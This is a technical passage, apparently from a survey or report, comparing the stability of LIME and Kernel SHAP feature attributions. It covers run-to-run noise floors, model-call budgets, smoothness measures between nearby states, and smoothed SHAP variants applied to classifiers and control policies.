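| Unit of an attribution | probability per standard deviation of the feature | probability |

Patel turned off LIME's quartile bins and had both methods report all 12 features, which avoids comparing two default shortlists. Twelve features give 4,094 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so Kernel SHAP had to sample them.

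Patel measured the noise floor as the median absolute difference in the attribution for age across all pairs of runs that differed only in their seed. Each person had five LIME runs, which give ten pairs, and three Kernel SHAP runs, which give three. If the noise is normally distributed, this median is about 0.95 times the noise's standard deviation.

The floor was 0.00033 for Kernel SHAP and 0.00223 for LIME, a ratio of 6.8. However, the two floors have different units, because Kernel SHAP's is a probability and LIME's is a probability per standard deviation of age. Patel therefore also divided each attribution by the sum of the absolute values of all 12 attributions. On that scale, a re-run typically changed the age attribution by 0.09 percent of the total for Kernel SHAP and 0.44 percent for LIME, which made LIME 5.1 times noisier.

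Kernel SHAP also ordered the features more consistently than LIME. The median rank correlation between two runs, which is 1 when both put the features in the same order, was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. In the median case, the top three features stayed the same for both methods, so LIME's noise mostly reordered the lower-ranked features.

### The quieter method responds more

Patel's main experiment changed the model's input slightly and compared the effect with the noise floor. Patel grouped people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with its bin's midpoint before passing it to the forest. Each explanation with binned ages used the same seed as its counterpart with exact ages.

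| Bins | Kernel SHAP: change ÷ own floor | LIME: change ÷ own floor | Kernel SHAP: change, % of total | LIME: change, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.16 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

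(The ratios to the floor use the raw attributions, and the percentages use the normalized ones.)

Kernel SHAP's normalized attribution changed 3.0 to 14.1 times as much as LIME's, and in all six conditions it changed more than it would have from a re-run on the same input. LIME's attribution changed more than it would have from a re-run in two conditions on the raw scale, and in only one on the normalized scale.

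A ratio below 1 means that someone who ran LIME once before binning and once after it, with new seeds, could not have told the effect of the bins from a re-run. Binning may still have affected LIME. The explanations before and after binning share their random draws, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise, while the floor compares runs with different draws.

The shared draws also affect Patel's figure that LIME's spread across repeats was 2.5 to 4.6 times Kernel SHAP's. The LIME standard deviations behind this figure are 0.01 to 0.09 percent of the total, far below LIME's floor of 0.44 percent. They evidently describe the spread of the change due to binning, from which most of the noise has already cancelled. The ratio of 5.1 is the better measure of run-to-run noise.

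Patel offers three explanations for Kernel SHAP's larger response. One is that, under the sum rule, any change in the prediction must show up in the SHAP values, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. Across people, the change in the age attribution correlated with the change in the predicted probability at 0.42 to 0.76 for Kernel SHAP and at about 0.10 for LIME. The effect is clearest in a linear model, where a feature's SHAP value is its slope times its distance from the mean. With three bins of equal width, the forest is given an age of 29.2 for everyone younger than about 41. In a linear model, the same binning would change a 40-year-old's SHAP value by nearly eleven times the yearly slope, without changing the slope.

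Another explanation is that binning gives the two methods different problems to solve. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, binning age inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original model with binned ages for both the person and the background data. A check on 12 people found no numerical difference. This equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because it still samples unbinned ages and fits a straight line to output that now changes in steps with age. A line that spans several steps averages them out. LIME's default kernel width for 12 features is 2.6 standard deviations, and Patel reports no change to it, so the line would span most of the age range.

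The remaining explanation is that LIME's noise hides a real change of similar size. This seems the weakest of the three explanations for the percentages in the table, because noise tends to increase absolute differences. It does explain why a user comparing two single runs would miss the change.

The design can't separate these explanations because each would produce a small change in LIME's output relative to its noise, and Patel varied neither LIME's neighbourhood nor its sample size. Patel suggests making the kernel narrower than a bin. LIME's response should then grow if its linear fit had been averaging out the steps, but not if noise had been hiding the change. With 12 features, a narrow kernel also discards most of LIME's samples, so the test would need many more samples, or samples drawn close to the person being explained.

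A larger response isn't necessarily a fault either, because binning gave the model a different input. It changed the predicted class for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people and shifted many probabilities slightly. But for 45 to 94 percent of people, depending on the bins, Kernel SHAP's age attribution changed by more than the 95th percentile of its noise while the predicted class stayed the same.

### Equal numbers of model calls

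Patel states that the two methods made different numbers of model calls. Kernel SHAP made 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 per explanation and LIME made 5,000, a twelfth as many. If LIME's noise is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, using 60,000 samples would divide its noise by √12 ≈ 3.5 and reduce the ratio from 5.1 to about 1.5.

This estimate assumes that the 1/√n rule holds from 5,000 to 60,000 samples, that Kernel SHAP's noise and the normalizing totals stay the same, and that compute depends only on the number of model calls. The rule is plausible with LIME's wide default kernel, which gives most samples meaningful weight in the fit.

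One can also equalize the budgets by cutting Kernel SHAP to 5,000 calls, which leaves 125 coalitions with 40 background rows each. That would hurt it more than the 1/√n rule suggests. By the listing rule described in the previous section, a budget of 1,500 lets the library include all 596 coalitions that keep or replace up to three features. These carry 71 percent of the weight, leaving 29 percent to 904 random coalitions. A budget of 125 covers only the 24 coalitions that keep or replace a single feature, and leaves 64 percent of the weight to 101 random ones. If the noise is proportional to the share of weight left to chance, divided by the square root of the number of random coalitions, it rises by a factor of

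(0.64/√101) / (0.29/√904) ≈ 6.5

| Budget | LIME samples | Kernel SHAP coalitions × background rows | LIME's noise ÷ Kernel SHAP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's settings | 5,000 | 1,500 × 40 | 5.1 (measured) |
| 60,000 calls each | 60,000 | 1,500 × 40 | about 1.5 (estimated) |
| 5,000 calls each | 5,000 | 125 × 40 | about 0.8 (estimated) |

The last row is the rougher of the two estimates because it also assumes that the regression fits coalitions of every size equally well, but it shows that LIME's disadvantage in this experiment could disappear at a small budget. A large enough budget favors Kernel SHAP. With 4,094 × 40 = 163,760 calls, it covers every coalition and its noise drops to zero, while LIME's noise keeps shrinking slowly.

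Kernel SHAP could also make fewer model calls by using fewer background rows. With 1,500 coalitions and three fixed rows, it would make only 4,500 calls and might still give nearly the same attributions on each run. But those attributions would explain how each person differs from three others, who may be quite unusual. A fair comparison therefore requires checking that the background is good enough for the question, as well as counting model calls.

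### How much of a ranking survives

Patel's floor gives the size of the noise in one feature's attribution. A reader who wants to know whether one feature truly ranks above another also needs the gap between them. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, combine the two. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets, which concern diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customers who cancel a service ("churn"). The 50 attributions of a feature form a distribution, and the authors measure how far two such distributions p and q overlap:

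d(p, q) = 1 − (∫ min(p, q)) / (∫ max(p, q))

The distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features where every pair has a distance at or above a threshold. Conti and colleagues set this threshold at 0.9.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ whose means differ by Δ, the paper derives d = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting d to 0.9 gives Φ(z) = 0.909 and z = 1.335, so the threshold requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. If four features have average attributions of 0.30, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, the necessary gap is 0.053. The top two features are far enough apart, but the third is only 0.03 below the second, so k is 2. Halving the standard deviation lowers the necessary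 gap to 0.027 and raises k to 4.

k-stability avoids comparing slopes with contributions because the gap and the noise have the same unit. But a method can also score well because its attributions are far apart, so a higher k doesn't prove that the noise is smaller.

Conti and colleagues report the percentage of inputs on which each method's k was at least as high as the other's. Subtracting each percentage from 100 gives the percentage of inputs on which the other method's k was strictly higher. Each cell below lists the percentage of inputs on which SHAP's k was strictly higher, then the percentage for LIME. The remaining inputs are ties.

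| Model | Churn | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 64 / 26 | 84 / 4 |
| Support vector machine | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 70 / 20 | 83 / 3 |
| Decision tree | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 77 / 10 | 77 / 7 |
| Logistic regression | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 87 / 3 | 80 / 10 |

The results depend much more on the dataset than on the model. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP returned the same attributions in every run, so any two features whose values differed at all counted as perfectly separated. The paper's explanation is the large number of samples. For the diabetes data, the reason is probably the small number of features. The standard version has eight, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate all 254 coalitions. The heart-disease data usually have 13 features and the mobile-phone data 20, so at ordinary budgets Kernel SHAP has to sample coalitions.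 On these two datasets, LIME did better in some of the comparisons.

The study gave both methods the same background data and the same `num_samples` setting, but they may still have made different numbers of model calls. For Kernel SHAP, the setting limits the number of coalitions, and each coalition is evaluated on every background row. With 100 background rows, a setting of 1,000 would therefore mean 1,000 calls for LIME and up to 100,000 for Kernel SHAP. The difference shrinks when there are fewer coalitions than the setting allows. With eight features and 20 background rows, Kernel SHAP needs only 254 × 20 = 5,080 calls, about as many as LIME makes by default.

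Conti and colleagues also tested whether fewer runs would be enough. The distances for LIME and SHAP changed little, except that five runs overstated the separation between features on the mobile-phone data. Five runs are therefore enough for a rough estimate of the noise floor, but more are needed to show that two closely ranked features are in the right order.

### Repeats on neural networks

LIME does better in some experiments on neural networks, most clearly in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026). That paper compares the two methods on models that predict the outcome of a business process, such as a hospital treatment or a loan application, from the events so far. The experiment used ten cases from each of 22 datasets, with ten seeds per case. Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the datasets. LIME had the higher stability score on five of the other ten when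 the model was a multilayer neural network, and on four when it was a set of boosted decision trees.

The score compares sets of events between runs, not the attributions themselves. To build each set, the authors added events in order of importance until they were enough to determine the prediction. Larger sets overlap more, whatever their quality. On the three datasets where LIME's lead on the neural network was widest, its sets contained 76 to 89 percent of the events and Kernel SHAP's contained 11 to 20 percent.

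| Dataset (neural network) | LIME: stability | LIME: share of events in set | Kernel SHAP: stability | Kernel SHAP: share of events in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC15_4_f2 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| BPIC15_1_f2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| BPIC15_2_f2 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Two random selections of 83 percent of the events would share about 83 percent of their members, so LIME's scores here are close to what chance could produce. Kernel SHAP's low scores are still cause for concern. These datasets have more than 300 types of event, and the models receive a separate group of inputs for each position in the sequence, so no practical number of samples covers more than a tiny fraction of the coalitions. Most controllers with a few dozen state features have far fewer inputs.

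*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) also reports a higher robustness score for LIME (17.8) than for SHAP (13.5) on a neural network trained on the census data. Both scores are far below 50, the paper's threshold for high instability. DeepLIFT scored 85 on the same network, although it makes no random draws once its reference input is fixed. The measure probably includes more than run-to-run noise, because a test that only re-ran each method on the same input should have given DeepLIFT a perfect score.

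Many comparisons check only whether the top features stay the same, which can hide LIME's noise completely. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), LIME returned the same top features in every run for 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The SHAP configurations repeated exactly in all cases because everything that could vary was fixed.

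Much of this kind of repeatability comes from fixing the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held trained models constant and drew 100 new background rows for each of five runs of Kernel SHAP. Their loan-default dataset has ten features, so their budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every possible coalition. By the argument of the previous section, all the remaining noise on that dataset comes from the background. Yet with a transformer network, the most important feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons between two runs. The attributions had moved very little, but many were so close together that a small shift changed their order. On the diabetes and German credit data, the leading feature kept its place in 96 to 97 percent of runs.

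Hwang and colleagues also tried using the centres of clusters in the data instead of random rows. This greatly reduced the differences between runs, but on the loan data the attributions were three to eight times as far from those computed with the full background as they were with random rows. A fixed or summarized background can make Kernel SHAP look steadier without making it more accurate. Patel describes only the sampling of coalitions as random, so the ratio of 5.1 probably leaves out the noise from choosing background rows, and a test that redrew the 40 rows each time would narrow the gap between the two methods.

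### From classifiers to control policies

The procedure carries over to a neural policy almost unchanged, since both methods only need a function that returns a number.

1. Freeze the policy and choose a set of states that it actually visits.
2. For each action dimension, run each method at least five times per state with new seeds, and record the model calls.
3. Divide each attribution by the summed absolute attributions for that action dimension, so that torques and thrusts, or slopes and contributions, become comparable.
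4. Take the absolute difference between every pair of runs, and report the median for each feature.
5. Repeat the Kernel SHAP runs with a new background each time, and report that floor separately.

In a state where all the attributions for an action dimension are close to zero, the normalization in step 3 turns a tiny amount of noise into a large share of the total. Reporting the noise floor in the action's units as well shows whether the noise is large enough to matter.

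The measured ratios carry over much less well. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear fit typically reproduced only about 55 percent of the variation in the forest's output. For a given number of samples, LIME's noise relative to its slopes is roughly proportional to √((1 − R²)/R²), where R² is the share of variation reproduced. On a policy with an R² of 0.9, this expression is 2.7 times smaller than on Patel's forest. Kernel SHAP's noise would probably fall too, because a nearly linear policy has few interactions. Either method's noise could fall by more, so the ratio of 5.1 can't be used to predict the ratio for a particular controller.

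The dependence on the number of features does carry over. The robot arm, with eight state features, is comparable to the diabetes data. The half-cheetah, with 17, is closer to the heart-disease and mobile-phone data, where Kernel SHAP usually did better.

The comparison of policy calls also changes when a policy has several action dimensions, because LIME needs a separate run for each and the Python SHAP library doesn't. At Patel's settings, a policy with four action dimensions would need 60,000 calls with Kernel SHAP and 20,000 with LIME. Raising LIME's budget to match would only triple its samples, and the estimated ratio would fall from 5.1 to about 2.9 instead of 1.5. A user can avoid the extra LIME calls by using the same seed for every action dimension and storing the policy's full action vector for each perturbed state. Four LIME explanations then need no more calls than one.

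## How attributions change between nearby states

More model calls reduce run-to-run noise, but an attribution can still change when the state does. Without this noise, LIME's slopes usually vary less between nearby states than SHAP values do if LIME uses a wide neighbourhood and no bins. Much of this difference arises because LIME's slopes and SHAP's contributions are different quantities. With LIME's default bins, its attributions can vary more than SHAP values do.

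### Two measures of smoothness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring how fast an explanation changes relative to its input. For a state x, their local Lipschitz ratio is

max over x′ within a distance ε of x: ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of attributions and ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. If the lever turns by 0.01 radians and its attribution goes from 0.28 to 0.29, the ratio for that pair of states is 1. If the attribution goes to −0.10 instead, the ratio is 38. A second version of the measure compares only recorded inputs with each other, which suits controllers because every recorded state is one the system can reach.

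For a controller, the ratio has units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. If the action is a torque and the feature an angle, the ratio is in newton-metres per radian for SHAP values and newton-metres per radian squared for LIME slopes, so the two aren't comparable.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes to allow comparisons between methods. Their Relative Input Stability, or RIS, is

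max over x′ near x: ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The divisions inside the bars are done separately for each feature, and the small constant ε_min prevents division by zero when the inputs nearly coincide. Despite the name, a higher RIS means a less stable explanation. RIS is computed only over neighbours with the same predicted class. A continuous policy has no classes, so one would instead require the two actions to be close, for example within 1 percent of the action's range.

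Percentage changes work badly for controllers because their attributions and state features often pass through zero. In the cart example, a = 2x₁ − x₂ and the distance x₁ averages 1 centimetre, so the SHAP value of x₁ is 2(x₁ − 1). When only x₁ changes, RIS equals |x₁/(x₁ − 1)|.

| Change in x₁ | Change in its SHAP value | Lipschitz ratio | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 to 3.05 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 2 | 1.5 |
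| 1.05 to 1.10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | −1.9 to −1.8 | 2 | 0.05 |

The policy and the explanation behave identically in all three rows, yet RIS varies by a factor of 400. It is large when the attribution is close to zero and small when the feature value is close to zero. A safer way to remove the units is to divide each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation in the stored states, and each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions.

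### How noise inflates both measures

Both measures count run-to-run noise as change if the two explanations use different seeds. Suppose the lever angle's attribution is truly 0.30 in two neighbouring states and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028. If the states are 0.01 radians apart, noise alone gives a Lipschitz ratio of about 2.8, although the true attribution does not change. If they are 0.001 radians apart, the ratio is 28. RIS rises in the same way. At a lever angle of 0.5 radians, a step of 0.01 is a 2 percent change in the input, while the noise is a 9 percent change in the attribution, so RIS is 4.7.

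Taking the maximum makes the problem worse because it selects the pair of runs that happens to differ most. Among 40 independent pairs, the largest difference is typically 2.4 standard deviations, which would raise the Lipschitz ratio from 2.8 to 6.7.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, instead average the change in the explanation over small random disturbances to the input. They score the explanation as 1/(1 + D), where D is that average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad run, but D still includes the noise floor. The score also depends on the units unless one normalizes the attributions first. A change of 0.5 newton-metres gives a score of 0.67, and the same change written as 500 millinewton-metres gives 0.002.

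Repeated runs make it possible to subtract the noise. For one attribution,

squared true change ≈ (average squared difference between runs in x and runs in x′) − (average squared difference between repeats in the same state)

where the last term averages the repeats in x and those in x′. In the example, both terms are about 0.0008 and the estimated change is zero. Using the same seed for both states also removes much of LIME's noise. For Kernel SHAP with few enough features to cover every coalition, it's enough to keep the same background.

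### LIME's slope is the slope of a blurred policy

Suppose LIME has binning off, no ridge penalty, and samples x + u, where the offsets u follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the explained state. With many samples of equal weight, the fitted slope for feature i is

slope_i = average of u_i · a(x + u) / σ²

The same expression gives the slope of a blurred version of the policy, whose output at x is the average of a(x + u). Moving x slightly moves the bell curve of samples with it, which changes the density at each sample by a fraction proportional to u_i/σ². The derivative of the blurred output is therefore the average of the action times u_i/σ², which is LIME's formula. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) and show that the derivative also equals the average of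 the policy's own gradient over the samples, which is why LIME in this form agrees with SmoothGrad.

Blurring limits how fast the slopes can change. Call a policy L-Lipschitz if its action never changes by more than L per unit of distance between states. Its gradient then never exceeds L. When the state moves by a small distance h, the density at each sample changes by a fraction hu/σ², where u is now the offset in the direction of the movement. The average gradient changes by at most

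h · L · (average of |u|) / σ² = h · L√(2/π) / σ

because the average absolute value of a normal variable is σ√(2/π). All the slopes together therefore change at a rate of at most 0.80·L/σ, however many features there are.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues give a smaller limit, L/(2σ), but it is too small by at least a factor of 1.6. For the policy a = L|x|, the blurred slope changes at a rate of 0.80·L/σ at x = 0. The error arises because their proof replaces the integral of the absolute difference between two probability densities with the total variation distance, which is half of that integral.

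The LIME library's default sampling makes the slopes steadier still, even with binning off. As calculated earlier, with eight features the weighted centre of the samples moves only 18 percent as far as the explained state, and the samples' weighted spread is 0.90 standard deviations. With standardised features, the limit is therefore 0.18 × 0.80·L/0.90 = 0.16·L.

### SHAP values follow the action

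SHAP has no setting that blurs the policy around the explained state. When the state moves by h, the kept features in each hybrid move with it and the replaced ones stay fixed, so each hybrid moves by at most h and each coalition's value v(S) changes by at most Lh. A feature's SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two such values, so it changes by at most 2Lh.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove this limit of 2L for each exact SHAP value and a limit of 2√d·L for all d values together. If a model is smooth only for most pairs of nearby inputs, their guarantee for SHAP holds only with some probability. In their experiments, training neural networks to have a smaller L made SHAP explanations more alike for nearby inputs. If a controller's explanations change sharply between nearby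 states, that may therefore be a reason to train a smoother policy instead of changing the explanation method.

For standardised features and σ = 1, the limit for all of LIME's slopes together is 0.80·L. The limit for all the SHAP values together is 5.7·L with eight features. These are worst cases, so SHAP values may not change seven times as fast as LIME's slopes on an actual policy.

The sum rule also sets a minimum on how much the SHAP values change between two states. With a fixed background, the SHAP values add up to the action minus a constant, so if the action changes by 0.3 newton-metres, the absolute changes in the SHAP values must add up to at least 0.3 newton-metres. LIME's slopes have no such minimum, and Patel gives this as one explanation for the binned-age results.

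### A linear policy with a noisy sensor

For the cart's policy, a = 2x₁ − x₂, unbinned LIME gives the slopes 2 and −1 in every state, so its attributions are perfectly smooth. The SHAP values are 2(x₁ − 1) and −(x₂ − 2), so they change with the state.

Suppose the cart stands still but the sensor for the distance x₁ has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 centimetres. The policy receives the noisy reading, so the force varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 newtons. The SHAP value of the distance varies by the same amount, because Kernel SHAP correctly attributes the variation in force to the distance. LIME's slope stays constant because the force is equally sensitive to the distance at every reading.

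### A step at zero

Now suppose a policy has a single feature x and outputs 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. If the stored states follow a standard normal distribution, the average action is 0.5. The SHAP value is then −0.5 for negative x and +0.5 for positive x, so it jumps by 1 at x = 0.

LIME's slope is the height of the bell curve at the step, which is the normal density with standard deviation σ evaluated at x.

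| Method | Just below 0 | Just above 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME slope, σ = 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.054 |
| LIME slope, σ = 0.1 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LIME, default quartile bins | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With σ = 1, LIME's slope rises and falls gently as the state passes the step, while the SHAP value jumps. Away from the step, the SHAP value is constant but LIME's slope still changes. A smoothness score therefore depends on which states one tests. SHAP may look smoother on average if few of the tested pairs straddle the step, but if the score takes the maximum, a single straddling pair can make SHAP look much worse.

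*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) uses a similar example with two features. The output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, and x₂ is fixed at 2. Default LIME and SHAP both give x₁ an attribution that stays constant on each side of zero. For SHAP, the formula gives −3.75 on one side and +3.75 on the other.

Blurring can also give an attribution the wrong sign. In their example, the output falls as x₂ grows when x₁ is between −0.4 and 0, but a local linear fit gave x₂ a positive attribution there because it included samples from the other side of the step.

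### When LIME is rougher than SHAP

Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood removes the blur. At the step, the fastest change in LIME's slope is 0.242/σ², so reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raises it from 0.24 to 24. The slope then peaks at 3.99 in a region only a few tenths wide, and the attribution rises sharply and falls back to near zero as the controller crosses that region. In practice, a narrow kernel also adds the run-to-run noise described earlier.

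LIME's default quartile bins cause jumps in the attributions even when the policy is linear. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that two states get the same LIME attributions if each feature falls into the same bin in both states, but that there is no limit on how much the attributions can differ between two states on either side of a bin's edge, however close they are. For the cart, assuming normally distributed features, default LIME gives the distance only four possible attributions.

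| Distance x₁ (centimetres) | Default LIME (newtons) | Kernel SHAP (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.01 | −5.5 | below −2.0 |
| −0.01 to 1.00 | −1.3 | −2.0 to 0 |
| 1.00 to 2.01 | 1.3 | 0 to 2.0 |
| Above 2.01 | 5.5 | above 2.0 |

If the cart stands at 2.01 centimetres with the same sensor noise of 0.05, about half the readings fall on each side of the edge, so LIME's attribution switches between 1.3 and 5.5 newtons. Its standard deviation is 2.1 newtons, 21 times SHAP's jitter. Averaging more runs for each reading doesn't help, because the jump is part of what default LIME calculates.

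Elsewhere in the bin, default LIME's attributions do not change, so the overall result again depends on which states are used. With this sensor noise, about 7 percent of the stored states lie within one noise standard deviation of a bin edge. If a controller had eight independent features measured with the same relative precision, about 44 percent of its states would be that close to an edge in at least one feature.

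### Converting slopes into contributions

To compare the methods on the same quantity, we can again convert unbinned LIME slopes into contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its mean. For the cart, these contributions equal the SHAP values in every state, so they also jitter by 0.10 newtons.

For other smooth policies, much of it disappears. A converted attribution changes both because the slope changes and because the feature's value does. If μ_i is the mean of feature i, its rate of change is at most

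L · (1 + 0.80·|x_i − μ_i| / σ)

With σ = 1, this gives 1.8·L for a feature one standard deviation from its mean, close to SHAP's limit of 2L. At two standard deviations it gives 2.6·L, so the converted LIME attribution could be rougher than SHAP's.

LIME and SHAP still differ at a step. With σ = 1, the converted LIME attribution is 0 at x = 0, 0.24 at x = 1 and 0.11 at x = 2, with no jumps. It changes at a rate of at most 0.40, while SHAP's rate of change across the step is unbounded. But the blurring that makes LIME smoother also hides part of the policy's behaviour, since the attribution is zero where the action switches and never reaches 0.5, the amount by which the action differs from its average.

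If a neural policy's action rises from 0 to 1 over a steep ramp of width w instead of a step, the SHAP value changes at a rate of 1/w along the ramp. LIME looks smoother if σ is much larger than w. If σ is much smaller than w, LIME resolves the ramp, and the slope it fits changes abruptly at both ends.

### Neighbourhood and smoothed versions of SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues adapted SHAP in two ways. Neighbourhood SHAP uses a local background, while Smoothed SHAP averages finished SHAP values over neighbouring states. Only Smoothed SHAP is designed to reduce jumps in attributions between nearby states.

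Neighbourhood SHAP gives each background state a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained state in the replaced features. The attributions then explain how the action differs from the average action in nearby states instead of the overall average. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP, and all the attributions approach zero as σ does. Trying several values of σ needs no extra model calls, since only the weights change. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions against σ instead of relying on a single value.

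On the step policy with σ = 1, Neighbourhood SHAP gives 0.50 just above zero, 0.12 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 2. The attribution now fades with distance from the step, as LIME's slope does. But it is −0.50 just below zero, so it still jumps by 1 at the step. The jump remains because Neighbourhood SHAP compares a smoothly changing local average with the policy's action, which changes abruptly at zero.

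Neighbourhood SHAP doesn't remove the jitter on the linear cart policy either. With independent, normally distributed features and σ equal to one standard deviation, it shrinks every attribution to a third of its original size. The jitter falls from 0.10 to 0.033 newtons, but its size relative to the attribution is unchanged. Comparing raw Lipschitz ratios would wrongly make the method look three times smoother.

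A narrow width also leaves few background states with much weight. With eight features and σ equal to one standard deviation, 100 background states have an effective sample size of about ten for the coalition that replaces every feature, even at the centre of the data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that attributions become more variable in sparse regions and suggest adapting the width there, for example so that the nearest 25 percent of background states never carry more than 75 percent of the weight.

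Smoothed SHAP replaces the jump with a gradual change. On the step policy with the same width, it gives 0 at the step, 0.38 at x = 1 and 0.49 at x = 2. With one feature, the neighbourhood and smoothed values add up to the ordinary SHAP value. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prove that smoothing limits how fast the attribution can change, and that the limit gets stricter as the width grows.

They also interpret the width as uncertainty about the true input. One can set it separately for each feature, making it positive for a noisy sensor and almost zero for a value known exactly. This suits controllers well, but it wouldn't steady the linear cart's attributions, because averaging a linear function over a symmetric neighbourhood returns its value at the centre, and the centre is still the noisy reading. Smoothed SHAP would help where sensor noise moves the reading back and forth across a sharp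 change in the policy.

Smoothed SHAP needs SHAP values for many neighbouring states. This takes little computation if SHAP values are already available for a large set of stored states, but much more if each new state needs its own set of neighbours.

### Experiments on neighbouring inputs

The early experiments give conflicting results. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on standard tabular datasets, then searched for the worst neighbour of each of 100 test points, with a budget of 40 evaluations per point for LIME and SHAP. They also tested image classifiers. They concluded that explanation methods are mostly not robust, and that methods like LIME and SHAP tend to be less stable than gradient-based ones. LIME was the least stable on handwritten digits.

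Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no repeated runs on the same input, so their search for the largest ratio could have found noise as well as real changes. The random forests add another difficulty because their output is piecewise constant and can jump between nearly identical inputs. They also ask whether an explanation should be steadier than its model. They answer that an explanation used for debugging should include the model's erratic behaviour, but one used to understand the process being modelled should focus on what the model uses consistently.

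*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models, and found SHAP the most robust by the local Lipschitz ratio and LIME the least robust overall. It used only three neighbours per input, created by adding standard normal noise. If the features were standardised, this noise typically moved each one by a standard deviation, which is a large change for a test of nearby inputs.

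Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues tested unbinned LIME with samples centred on the input. They used small neural networks with 2, 11 and 15 features, and compared each input's explanation with those of ten neighbours about 0.1 standard deviations away in each feature. The largest difference fell towards zero as the number of samples grew, so much of the apparent roughness at small sample sizes was noise. The difference also fell faster with a smaller sampling width σ, although the theoretical limit on how quickly explanations can change is looser there. Noise would explain this if it dominated the measurements, because LIME is less noisy on a smooth network when the neighbourhood is smaller.

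Two more recent comparisons favour LIME. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble on 32 datasets. It measured the average change in the explanation across 20 slightly altered copies of each input. The results were grouped by model accuracy, and LIME's mean change was smaller in every group. In one group of accurate models, it was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP.

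The settings probably explain much of this gap. Both methods used 200 samples, while the datasets averaged about 93 features, so Kernel SHAP sampled a tiny fraction of the coalitions and its attributions must have been very noisy. LIME used ridge regression with a kernel width of 0.1, which is so narrow that most samples may have had almost no weight. The ridge penalty would then have shrunk the slopes towards zero in every state. LIME's attributions also tracked the models' behaviour less well than Kernel SHAP's, which fits this explanation.

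Another result from the same benchmark suggests that the measurements were noisy or on different scales. In the group just mentioned, LIME's mean largest change was 0.172, below its mean average change of 0.181, which is impossible if both figures describe the same set of altered inputs. Pereira and colleagues report no noise floor that would allow a correction.

*Beyond single-model XAI* has the advantage of testing neural networks. Its robustness score is the average rank correlation between the explanation of an input and those of its neighbours, multiplied by 100. The paper creates each neighbour by mixing the input with about 5 percent of a typical example from a nearby cluster, which keeps the neighbour realistic. LIME scored higher than SHAP on all five datasets.

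| Dataset | Features | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 85.0 |
| Bank marketing | 14 | 33.1 | 10.3 | 78.7 |
| Home-equity credit | 16 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 84.2 |
| Cancer | 15 | 56.1 | 17.3 | 98.4 |
| White wine | 9 | 54.0 | 36.1 | 93.0 |

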